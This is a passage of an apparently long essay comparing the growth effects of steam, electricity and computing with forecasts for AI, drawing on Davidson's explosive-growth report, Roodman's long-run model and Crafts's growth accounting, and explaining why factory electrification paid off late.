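Growth can slow even while a new technology is helping, because the effects of older ones are wearing off. Baily and colleagues apply this point to AI. Machine learning made companies such as Amazon and Facebook more productive, and its contribution is already in the recent growth rate. If that contribution is now fading, generative AI must first replace it, and only what it adds beyond that will speed up growth. They suggest that the digital revolution may be "baked into the productivity trend", with generative AI as its latest form.

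For example, suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year, and machine learning and other recent software provide 0.4 percentage points of that. If their contribution falls to 0.1 points while generative AI adds 0.3, generative AI would account for a fifth of all growth, but the growth rate would still be 1.5%.

Baily and colleagues do not know how quickly the gains from older technologies are fading. They expect generative AI to make a noteworthy difference, but they are less confident than McAfee that it will come quickly, because firms need time to make the complementary investments. They cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI will eventually raise American labour productivity by 15%. That would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years, but only about 0.35 points if spread over forty, and fading gains from older technologies could easily cancel out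 the smaller increase.

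## The case that AI falls outside the class

McAfee and Baily and colleagues disagree about when AI will pay off, but both picture it as something that helps people work and do research. The strongest case against comparing AI with steam, electricity and computing is that it may one day do the work without them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Steam engines, electric motors and computers raised what each worker could produce, but firms still needed people to run them and to invent the next improvement.
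2. In rich countries extra output does not lead to extra people, so the supply of workers and researchers limits how fast the economy can grow.
3. AI that could do nearly all work, including research, would remove this limit, because firms could spend extra output on building more AI.
4. Growth would then no longer depend on the number of people, and the growth rates of the past century would be a poor guide to it.

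In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu used this reasoning to explain why growth stayed near 2% through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and the spread of computers. None of these could fully replace a worker, so labour still came from the human population, which can grow by only a few per cent a year. The supply of computer chips, by contrast, can grow as fast as investment allows. If Besiroglu is right, the steady trend that Clancy relies on has little bearing on machines that can work without people, because it reflects only machines that needed them.

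### Davidson's explanation of long-run growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets out this case at length, building on growth models by economists including Philippe Aghion and William Nordhaus. The report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examines whether explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, could occur by 2100. Davidson's shorter post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the pace with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. With growth ten times as fast, it would have taken seven years.

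Davidson notes that income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Extending that record gives growth of about 2% until 2100. But over the past 10,000 years, the growth rate of world output has risen. On the estimates Davidson uses, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took more than 6,000 years and the next took about 500. Extending this longer record gives explosive growth within decades.

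In Davidson's explanation, both records depend on whether extra output could become extra labour. For most of history, a better farming method meant more food, and more food meant more people, some of whom had further ideas. Davidson gives an illustration in which every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small population takes 3,000 years to have the first 100. After doubling, it takes 1,000 years to have the next 100, and after doubling again, it takes 300.

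Ideas let output grow faster than inputs because using an idea does not use it up. Twice as many farmers with twice as much land and equipment can grow twice as much food. If the larger population also invents a better plough, every farm can copy it, so output more than doubles.

Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas now raised incomes instead of population. This broke the loop between population growth and new ideas, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because people could invest extra output in more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

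| Period | What extra output leads to | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people | Speeds up |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people | Roughly steady |
| Once AI can replace workers | More AI workers | Speeds up again |

Davidson reaches the same conclusion from models that economists built to explain growth since 1900. Suppose a manufacturer makes a billion laptops and gives them to the people who would benefit most. Output would rise, but after ten billion laptops, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be left to use them. If AI could use the laptops too, the manufacturer could keep raising output by making more of both. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

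Davidson favours a theory in which steady progress since 1900 has required an ever larger number of researchers, because discoveries have become harder to make. The theory therefore does not treat 2% growth as the natural state of a rich economy. The world's population is growing more slowly, and growth in the number of researchers will probably slow too, so Davidson expects income growth to slow without advanced AI.

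### Doubts about the ancient record

Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted an equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks, it is:

growth rate = s × (world output)ᴮ

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. The growth rate is constant if B is zero and rises as the economy expands if B is above zero. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman puts B at about 0.55. Each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 46%, since 2 to the power of 0.55 is about 1.46. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043.

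This date is early partly because the model overestimates recent growth. According to Davidson, its median estimate for 2019 was 7.1%, when the world economy was growing at about 3%. With B at 0.55, growth would take roughly 20 years to rise from 7.1% to 30%, but about 55 years to rise from 3%. Davidson built an alternative model that starts from the actual growth rate and gives more weight to recent data. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

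A more basic problem is that no measurements of world output exist for 5000 BCE. The main evidence for a link between population and invention comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions is a small sample, and Davidson allows that other differences could explain part of the pattern. Eurasia, for example, may have started with more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

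Ben Garfinkel, whose post Roodman was commenting on, doubts that growth accelerated smoothly. Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel, tested Kremer's theory in a master's thesis using radiocarbon dates, which Lintz considers better evidence than Kremer's population estimates. In a comment on Davidson's post, Lintz reports a few jumps in population, long periods of stagnation and no clear overall pattern until the past few hundred years. China's population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming arrived. Lintz also warns that parts of the thesis were rushed. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky still considers the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

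Roodman accepts that growth may have risen in bursts. When fitted only to data up to 1700, his model gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. A history of bursts would make a smooth extrapolation to the 2040s hard to defend, but it would not rule out another burst. In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson extrapolated from the few known bursts and suggested that the economy might double every few days or weeks after the next one. Hanson also expects AI to take decades to have a big effect, which is compatible with this extrapolation as long as today's AI does not start the next burst.

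### General-purpose and revolutionary technologies

The spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution are the largest changes in the long record, whether growth rose smoothly or in bursts. In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), Garfinkel uses them to distinguish two kinds of effect AI might have. AI is already beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. Judging by electricity and the digital computer, it will transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and at different times in different places. Garfinkel thinks AI would also be a "revolutionary technology", most like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, if it ultimately replaced human labour in most areas. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw a similar line in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), placing those two revolutions a level above electricity.

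Garfinkel thinks AI could resemble electricity for years before becoming a rarer kind of technology. A slow start would therefore be consistent with either kind.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further and denies that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. It argues that every earlier technology complemented human thought, while AI imitates it. The claim about earlier technologies is too sweeping because, as Clancy points out, books took over some of the work of passing on knowledge in person, and electronic computers replaced people who did calculations by hand. Growth stayed steady through the twentieth century even as computers took over that work. For Davidson's argument, the important difference is how much of people's work AI could take over, since a machine that replaces thought in one task still leaves people doing the others.

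Classing AI as a revolution also gives limited support to the idea of a sudden change, because the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a very large rise in growth but hardly for a quick one. World growth rose over the whole period from 1500 to 1900, and Garfinkel has suggested that this was a single slow increase.

### A large effect that arrives late

Steam, electricity and computing each took a long time to raise growth, and raised it only modestly. AI could differ from them in only one of these respects. McAfee expects AI's economic benefits to arrive within the decade but cites a gain of only 0.4 percentage points a year. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, thinks double-digit growth is plausible but would take decades to arrive.

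Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year for 30 years and then by 10% a year for 15. After 45 years, it is about three times as large as one that grew by 2% throughout. For the first 30 years, Hanson would be right about the delay, and nobody could tell the two economies apart by their growth rates. After that, Syverson's range of 1 to 1.5 extra points would be far too low.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* distinguishes the speed of AI's economic impact from its size. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones.

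Faster growth could be delayed even after AI had learned to do every job. The first AI workers would be few compared with a human workforce of billions, and firms would have to build many more before they made much difference to total output. In the models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30%, although Davidson expected it to take only years in practice. Davidson also conceded in 2021 that the economy showed none of the signs one would expect before growth accelerated sharply, and took this as evidence against explosive growth in the following 20 years.

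### What AI would have to be able to do

The case depends on AI much more capable than the call-centre and programming assistants that McAfee describes. A firm whose programmers work faster with a better tool still needs programmers. Davidson thinks that for explosive growth, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge research, starting new businesses, and running and upgrading factories. It would also have to cost less than the people it replaced. In many growth models, the condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, rises above 1.

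Davidson's rough minimum is a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top-quality person could do remotely. Physical work such as building, nursing or moving goods would require robots, which Davidson believes virtual workers would soon design. In a 2023 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson roughly calculated that if each robot weighed 50 kilograms, and factories produced the same total weight of robots as they now produce of cars, the world would gain around a billion robots a year. Weight is a crude measure, because a car factory cannot simply switch to making robots, but the calculation suggests that the quantity of material would not be the main obstacle.

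The range of tasks AI can do matters as much as how well it does each one because, as in the model Clancy uses, the tasks left to people would still limit growth. Davidson therefore requires AI to speed up automation across production, research and the deployment of new technologies.

### Davidson's probabilities

In the main text of the 2021 report, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. An appendix gives a central estimate of about 30% for a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which world output per person grows by over 30% a year. The shorter post puts the figure at about 25%, though Davidson warns that on another day it might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. In reply to a comment on the post, Davidson said that the appendix's estimates assume civilisation does not collapse.

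The appendix derives the 30% in steps. Davidson gives a 45% chance that someone develops a virtual worker by 2080, early enough for growth to speed up before the end of the century. If that happens, he gives an 80% chance that AI tends to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying the three gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total close to 30%.

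The 60% is close to Besiroglu's 65% for a similar question and far above Clancy's 10 to 20%, though both of them set the threshold at 20% growth. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how far to trust growth models in an economy unlike any they were built to describe. Clancy points out that economists simplify their models to suit ordinary conditions, and that simplifications that are harmless now may not be when growth is ten times as fast. Davidson accepts the point but gives it little weight, lowering one estimate from 90% to 80% to allow for it.

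Economists who forecast long-run growth have generally been even more doubtful than Clancy. In a survey that Davidson reviews, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned advanced AI. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, so the survey is only weak evidence against Davidson's argument.

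Davidson considered a slowdown more likely than an explosion, giving a probability of about 40% to growth near or below the bottom of its recent range. He gave only about 8% to growth that stays above 5% for more than 20 years without becoming explosive. Crawford's double-digit growth would fall into this category if it never reached the explosive threshold of 30%. Davidson's mechanism makes that outcome unlikely, because once extra output can buy extra workers, growth keeps accelerating until something stops it.

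Davidson has since become more confident. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson called explosive growth "a default" once AI matches human abilities, and thought it might do so within the next few decades. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) later simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation rises to infinity within six years.

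## What steam, electricity and computing added to growth, and when

Hanson, McAfee and Davidson cite the history of earlier technologies but draw different lessons from it. Much of the numerical evidence comes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, had estimated how much computing added to American growth. Crafts applied their method to steam and electricity to make the three comparable.

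For steam, capital deepening is the growth in horsepower per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. Crafts adds to this the growth in total factor productivity in the industry supplying the technology, multiplied by that industry's output as a share of GDP.

### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth for the next sixty years. In a 2003 working paper, Crafts put its peak contribution at 0.38 percentage points a year, in 1850–70, and its contribution in 1870–1910 at 0.21 points. For the version published in 2004, Crafts added steamships, which raised the two figures to 0.41 and 0.31. The published estimates, in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth, are:

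| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Railways provided most of steam's peak contribution to growth. The stationary engine, which pumped mines and turned factory machinery, never added more than 0.14 percentage points a year. Railways also added to growth within a few decades of becoming possible. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 Britain's railway capital was worth 30% of GDP. Much of steam's long delay was therefore the time it took to develop engines good enough for railways.

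Early steam engines burned too much coal. Newcomen engines used about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Watt's later engine cut this to 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines cut it to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and very high-pressure engines needed only 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Engineers took decades to develop the stronger boilers that high pressure required, and they lacked a good theory of heat until about 1850. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, adds that the price of steam power fell much more slowly than that of computers.

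Adoption also depended on local conditions. Tin miners in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, adopted high-pressure steam engines early, and by the early 1830s the engines were saving them £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed steady power, so the same engines did not pay there until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

Steam also had to compete with water wheels, which remained cheaper for many users. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. In 1830 steam and water each supplied 165,000 horsepower in Britain, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the capital stock. By 1870 the annual cost had fallen to £8 and steam supplied nine times as much power as water, but almost half of that steam power was used in mining and cotton textiles, while farms and most services hardly used any.

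Steamships followed the same pattern a little later. A steamship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous power in 1838, but its coal left little room for cargo. In 1870 steam was economic only for voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, more efficient engines and lighter steel hulls had made steam practical between Britain and the Far East.

### The saving from cheaper horsepower

Crafts's calculation for stationary engines between 1870 and 1910 shows why even a large improvement in steam power had a small effect on growth. In constant prices, the annual cost of a horsepower, including coal, labour, interest and wear, fell from £7.9 to £4.0. By the end of the period Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower. The saving was therefore:

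(£7.9 − £4.0) × 9.66 million = about £37.7 million a year

This was 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, it comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

Capital deepening added somewhat more. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income, so the contribution was 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 points. The two parts add up to the 0.14 points in the table.

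At 1870 costs, all the horsepower in use in 1910 would have cost about £76 million a year, or 3.7% of GDP. Even if steam power had become free over those forty years, the saving would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Steam could have had a larger effect only if it also changed what firms did with power.

If anything, the calculation overstates the direct saving. It values every horsepower used in 1910 at its 1870 cost, although many firms bought engines only because engines had become cheap. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, makes the same point about estimates of the savings from railways.

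### Electricity in the United States

Electricity's contribution was larger and came sooner. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that it added 0.56 points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points in the last ten of those years. That implies an average of about 0.35 points for the first twenty. (These figures are for growth in total output. For labour productivity, Crafts's 2002 paper gives a very similar 0.54 points for the whole period.)

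Spillovers made up about 0.7 of the 0.98 percentage points that electricity added to annual growth in the 1920s. These are productivity gains in the firms that use a technology, beyond the return on the equipment those firms buy. Without spillovers, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year even in its best decade, less than steam at its peak. Crafts left spillovers out of the steam estimates, so the comparison between the two technologies depends heavily on how well economists have measured them.

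The evidence for electricity's effect on growth comes from a surge in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American factories grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over those ten years it rose by 76% in manufacturing, compared with about 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming.

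The surge was also broad, with productivity growth accelerating in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished yeast-like growth, which raises the whole economy together, from mushroom-like growth, which appears in scattered places for unrelated reasons. He found the mushroom pattern in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s, whereas David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s, which suggests a cause common to most factories.

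Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, as regional utilities cut their prices and firms built new plants around electric motors. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

But David and Wright think electricity was only part of the explanation. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this migration, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it for good. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Workers changed jobs less often and employers became choosier about hiring. Reliable, long-serving workers were especially valuable in electrified factories, where one person's mistake could disrupt the whole flow of production, so electrification and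 the changes in the labor market reinforced each other.

Crafts took the spillover figure from a companion study by David and Wright, which compared industries by how widely they had adopted electric motors for individual machines. Their results imply that these motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in manufacturing. Since manufacturing made up about 30% of the economy, the motors added about 0.7 points (0.3 × 2.4) to national productivity growth. On this estimate, electricity accounts for a little under half of the surge in manufacturing productivity.

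Later work casts doubt on even that much. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, made new productivity estimates for 1899–1941 that cover more industries and measure labour quality better. They found slower growth than the older data had shown. They also tested and rejected the claim that spillovers from great inventions such as electricity drove that growth, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017). They credited an American system of innovation that let new firms and methods displace old ones. Crafts thus helped to undermine the data behind the largest part of the earlier electricity estimate. The published version, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), still finds that growth was spread across many industries, so that finding has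 held up better than the spillover explanation for it.

### Computing in the United States

For computing, Crafts tabulates revised estimates by Oliner and Sichel, which cover hardware, software and communications equipment. American labour productivity grew by 1.36% a year in 1974–90, and computing contributed 0.68 percentage points of that. It contributed 0.87 points of the 1.54% annual growth in 1991–95 and 1.79 points of the 2.43% in 1996–2001. Computing's share of labour productivity growth therefore rose from half in the first period to nearly three quarters in the last.

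By these estimates, when Solow joked in 1987 that computers were missing from the productivity statistics, they were already adding more to growth each year than steam ever had. Growth was slow because everything else together was adding only about 0.7 percentage points. Computing equipment also made up a much larger share of the capital stock than steam had at a similar stage. Steam engines, railways and steamships did not reach computing's 1980s share until the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

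Crafts concludes that the real paradox is "why economists expected more sooner" from computing. Compared with steam, the computers of the 1980s were impressively quick to add to growth.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013) that computing's contribution to labour productivity growth fell after the boom, to 0.64 percentage points a year in 2004–12. This was far below its level during the boom and slightly below that of 1974–95, but still more than a third of all labour productivity growth.

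Part of the fall occurred because much of the equipment industry moved abroad. Growth accounting includes productivity gains from making computers in a country's growth only if the computers are made there. Between 2000 and 2012, the share of American business output that came from computer hardware, communications equipment and semiconductors fell by more than 70%. But the contribution from using computers also fell, so offshoring cannot explain all of the decline.

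Byrne and colleagues argued that the information technology revolution was not over and that official statistics understated progress in semiconductors. They expected labour productivity to grow by about 1.8% a year, with a reasonable chance of 2.25% or more. Chad Syverson, commenting on their paper in *Will history repeat itself?*, pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed at roughly the same stage of electrification, then accelerated again. Computing brought no similar acceleration in the rest of the 2010s, when American productivity growth stayed slow.

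### Dates, delays and peaks

The table sets the three technologies side by side. Contributions are in percentage points of annual growth.

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (United States) | Computing (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Watt's patent, 1769 | First commercial power stations, early 1880s | Transistor, late 1940s; or personal computer, early 1980s |
| Early contribution | 0.01–0.02 (1760–1830) | About 0.35 (1899–1919) | 0.68 (1974–90) |
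| Peak period | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 |
| Delay before the peak | 80 to 100 years | About 40 years | About 50 years from the transistor, or 15 from the personal computer |
| Peak contribution | 0.41 | 0.98 (about 0.3 without spillovers) | 1.79 |
| Later contribution | 0.31 (1870–1910) | No comparable estimate | 0.64 (2004–12) |

Crafts concluded in a 2002 paper that the wait for a significant payoff "has fallen over time". It clearly fell from steam to electricity, but whether it fell again with computing depends on the starting point. Counting from the personal computer gives a very short wait, but firms had been using larger computers for decades by then. Counting from the transistor gives a wait slightly longer than electricity's.

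However, the transistor is more comparable to Faraday and Henry's electrical experiments of the 1830s than to a commercial power station. Daly counts nearly a century from those experiments to the transformation of American factories. Steam's equivalent would be the Newcomen engine of the early eighteenth century, which came well over a hundred years before steam's contribution to growth peaked. Measured from these technical beginnings, the delay gets shorter with each technology, but even the shortest, computing's, is about fifty years.

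Steam's annual contribution to growth was small but stayed near its peak for sixty years, while computing's was large and faded within about a decade. A rough sum of the annual contributions shows that steam added about 26 percentage points to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1910, and computing added about 27 points in America between 1974 and 2001. A technology with a modest annual effect can therefore add as much in total as one that produces a boom, but it takes much longer to do so.

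All three sets of figures come from the leading economy of the time, and other countries may gain less. Crafts cites estimates that computing added 0.57 percentage points a year in Britain in 1990–95 and 0.97 in 1995–2000. The later figure is more than twice steam's peak but a little over half the American figure for computing.

### Spillovers, alternatives and prices

The estimates for the technologies differ partly because economists measured them differently. The largest problem is spillovers, which only the electricity estimate includes. Crafts argues that steam's spillovers were negligible before 1850. Inventors had designed the main textile machines of the Industrial Revolution for other sources of power, and canals had allowed cities such as Birmingham and Manchester to grow before the railways came. After 1850, better engines and cheap shipping may have brought larger spillovers by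 helping factories to cluster and countries to specialise.

Crafts's 2001 paper makes the deliberately generous assumption that steam was responsible for all the growth in total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. This adds 0.22 percentage points a year to steam's contribution to growth. Even so, steam contributed less in 1830–60 than computing did before 1995.

Nobody had found clear spillovers from computing by the time Crafts wrote. A study of American industries from 1974 to 1991 detected no effect of computer investment on total factor productivity. In the late 1990s, productivity growth outside the computer industry seemed to double, and many economists took this as a sign of spillovers. Most of the acceleration had disappeared in the revised data that Crafts used two years later. If computing had large spillovers, its true contribution was greater than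 1.79 points, but the evidence for them is weaker than for electricity.

Growth accounting also does not show what would have happened without the technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that capital deepening should not count as a technology's contribution, because investors could have earned a normal return elsewhere. On this view, only gains in total factor productivity count, and the peak contributions are 0.21 points for steam, 0.75 for electricity and 0.77 for computing. Computing's lead over electricity is then very small, because more than half of computing's contribution came from the amount of equipment firms bought.

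Crafts suggests that many economists would place the true contribution between Fogel's measure and the full one. Without computers, firms would have bought other equipment, but they would probably have earned less from it. The distinction matters for AI because spending on data centres can raise measured growth even if the same money would have done nearly as much good elsewhere.

The way prices are measured biases the comparison in computing's favour. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. If this year's machine costs the same as last year's but is twice as powerful, they treat the price as having halved and count the purchase as twice as much investment. Nobody has made this adjustment for steam engines or electric motors. Britain long used a more traditional method for computers, and in 1979–89 its official computer prices fell 7.3 percentage points a year more slowly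 than America's.

Using that gap, Crafts estimates that quality adjustment raises computing's contribution by a little less than 0.2 points a year. Without it, computing's contribution before 1995 would be around 0.5 points, close to electricity's average for 1899–1929 and well above steam's. The bias for steam is smaller than it might seem, because Crafts measured steam engines by horsepower, which already captures much of the improvement in their quality.

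### Average or trend

The table supports two quite different predictions for AI. The first averages the three technologies. Their peak contributions average about 1.1 points a year, and their delays average about 45 years if computing is dated from the personal computer. A delay of that length after the release of ChatGPT would put AI's peak in the late 2060s.

The other prediction comes from the trend, in which each peak was about twice as high as the one before and each delay was half as long or less. If AI continued the pattern, its contribution would peak around 2030 at between 3 and 4.5 points a year. Someone who treats AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology could therefore expect either a modest gain in forty years or an unprecedented boom within five.

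The method gives a rough sense of how demanding the second forecast is. Suppose AI equipment and software came to earn 10% of national income, well above the 6.3% that all computing capital earned in 1996–2001, and the amount of this capital per hour worked grew by 25% a year. Capital deepening would then add 2.5 percentage points. To reach 3.7 points, near the middle of the range, progress in making AI would have to add another 1.2 points. The comparable figure for computing peaked at 0.77.

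The trend in peaks also depends on which estimates are used. Without electricity's disputed spillovers, the three figures are 0.41, 0.3 and 1.79, so the whole rise comes from computing. By Fogel's measure, nearly all of the rise comes between steam and electricity. The trend in delays depends just as much on counting computing's delay from the personal computer. If it is counted from the transistor instead, the delays in the table are about 80, 40 and 50 years, which would give a forecaster no reason to expect AI's peak by 2030.

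Including steam makes the average less useful as a guide to AI. Steam's early contribution was tiny on every measure, largely because engineers did not understand their engines and the industry was a very small part of the economy. Neither is true of AI. Without steam, the average peak rises to about 1.4 points and the delay is roughly 30 to 45 years, depending on the starting point for computing.

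These figures are contributions to growth, not increases in the growth rate. Computing was already adding 0.68 points a year before its boom, so the boom raised its contribution by only about 1.1 points, to about 1.8. American labour productivity growth rose by almost the same amount, from 1.36% to 2.43% a year. An AI boom that also added 1.8 points a year could raise the growth rate by much less than that, because part of AI's contribution may only replace fading gains from older technologies.

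## Why the gains came late

Electricity is the best-documented case of delayed gains. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to run machinery in 1883, yet productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, where he offered it as a possible explanation for Solow's paradox.

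### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine drove long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

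Manufacturers at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could then stop one group while the others ran, and put departments in separate wings. A few manufacturers gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

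Unit drive let manufacturers place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Overhead cranes could move through the space where shafts had hung. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that factories no longer needed walls strong enough to support the shafting, and firms could build lighter, single-storey plants.

These changes mattered far more than cheaper power. Devine estimates that driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of production costs, probably nearer a twentieth, so even a large saving on power would have barely reduced total costs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings and probably describe the better results.

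The table, from Devine's figures, shows how electric motors spread through American manufacturing. The productivity columns are indexes in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the first twenty years and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then recovered sharply. This fits the view that factories first added motors to their old equipment and only later replaced it, although the fall began before factories used electricity.

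### Why manufacturers waited

Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive by about 1904, some twenty years before it became standard. According to David and Wright, manufacturers waited mainly because replacing a plant that still worked was not profitable.

Replacing a working steam-driven plant could lose money even if an electric one was cheaper to run. For example, an old steam plant might spend $10 on wages, fuel and materials for each unit it makes, while a new electric plant would spend $7, plus $4 a unit to repay the cost of building it. The owner of the old plant does better to keep it, because $10 is less than $11. Someone with no plant would have to spend $4 a unit on building either kind, so they would choose electric at $11 over steam at $14. New factories therefore electrified first, and the rest followed as old plants wore out or as demand justified new ones. One Maine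 shoe factory was still turning its old shafts with electric motors in 1962.

Equipment for electric power also took time to develop. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas machines sharing a motor rarely all needed full power at once.

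Electricity was slow to become cheap. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that its inflation-adjusted price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but ten years later utilities supplied 57% of it. Regulation contributed to this change by freeing utilities from the control of individual towns, which let them build regional networks.

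Factories did not become more productive just by installing electric motors. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free, partly because customers needed help to use them well.

David adds that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth the most only after it is more than halfway through its spread. If a new method cuts costs by 20%, raising its use from 5% to 10% of production doubles the number of users but lowers average costs by only 1% of their original level. Raising its use from 45% to 55% lowers them by 2%. Adoption usually rises fastest, in percentage points, near the middle of the spread, so in the early years use can grow rapidly while the economy gains little.

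When Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, they had spread through the economy about as far as electricity had spread through factories in 1900. David concluded that it was too soon to be disappointed in them.

### Evidence that electricity paid off sooner

David's account relies heavily on figures for whole industries. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses finer data, on individual industries within each American county between 1890 and 1940. To isolate the effect of electricity, Fiszbein and colleagues used differences in how much energy industries used before electrification and how close counties were to early hydroelectric plants. They found that gains in labour productivity were "rapid and long-lasting, in contrast with established narratives", and that organisational changes followed quickly.

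*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) compares individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

These findings can be consistent with a late national surge, because a factory may gain soon after it electrifies, while the national surge comes only once enough factories have done so. On this reading, the delay came mostly before adoption, and factory owners did not need decades to learn how to use motors they had already bought.

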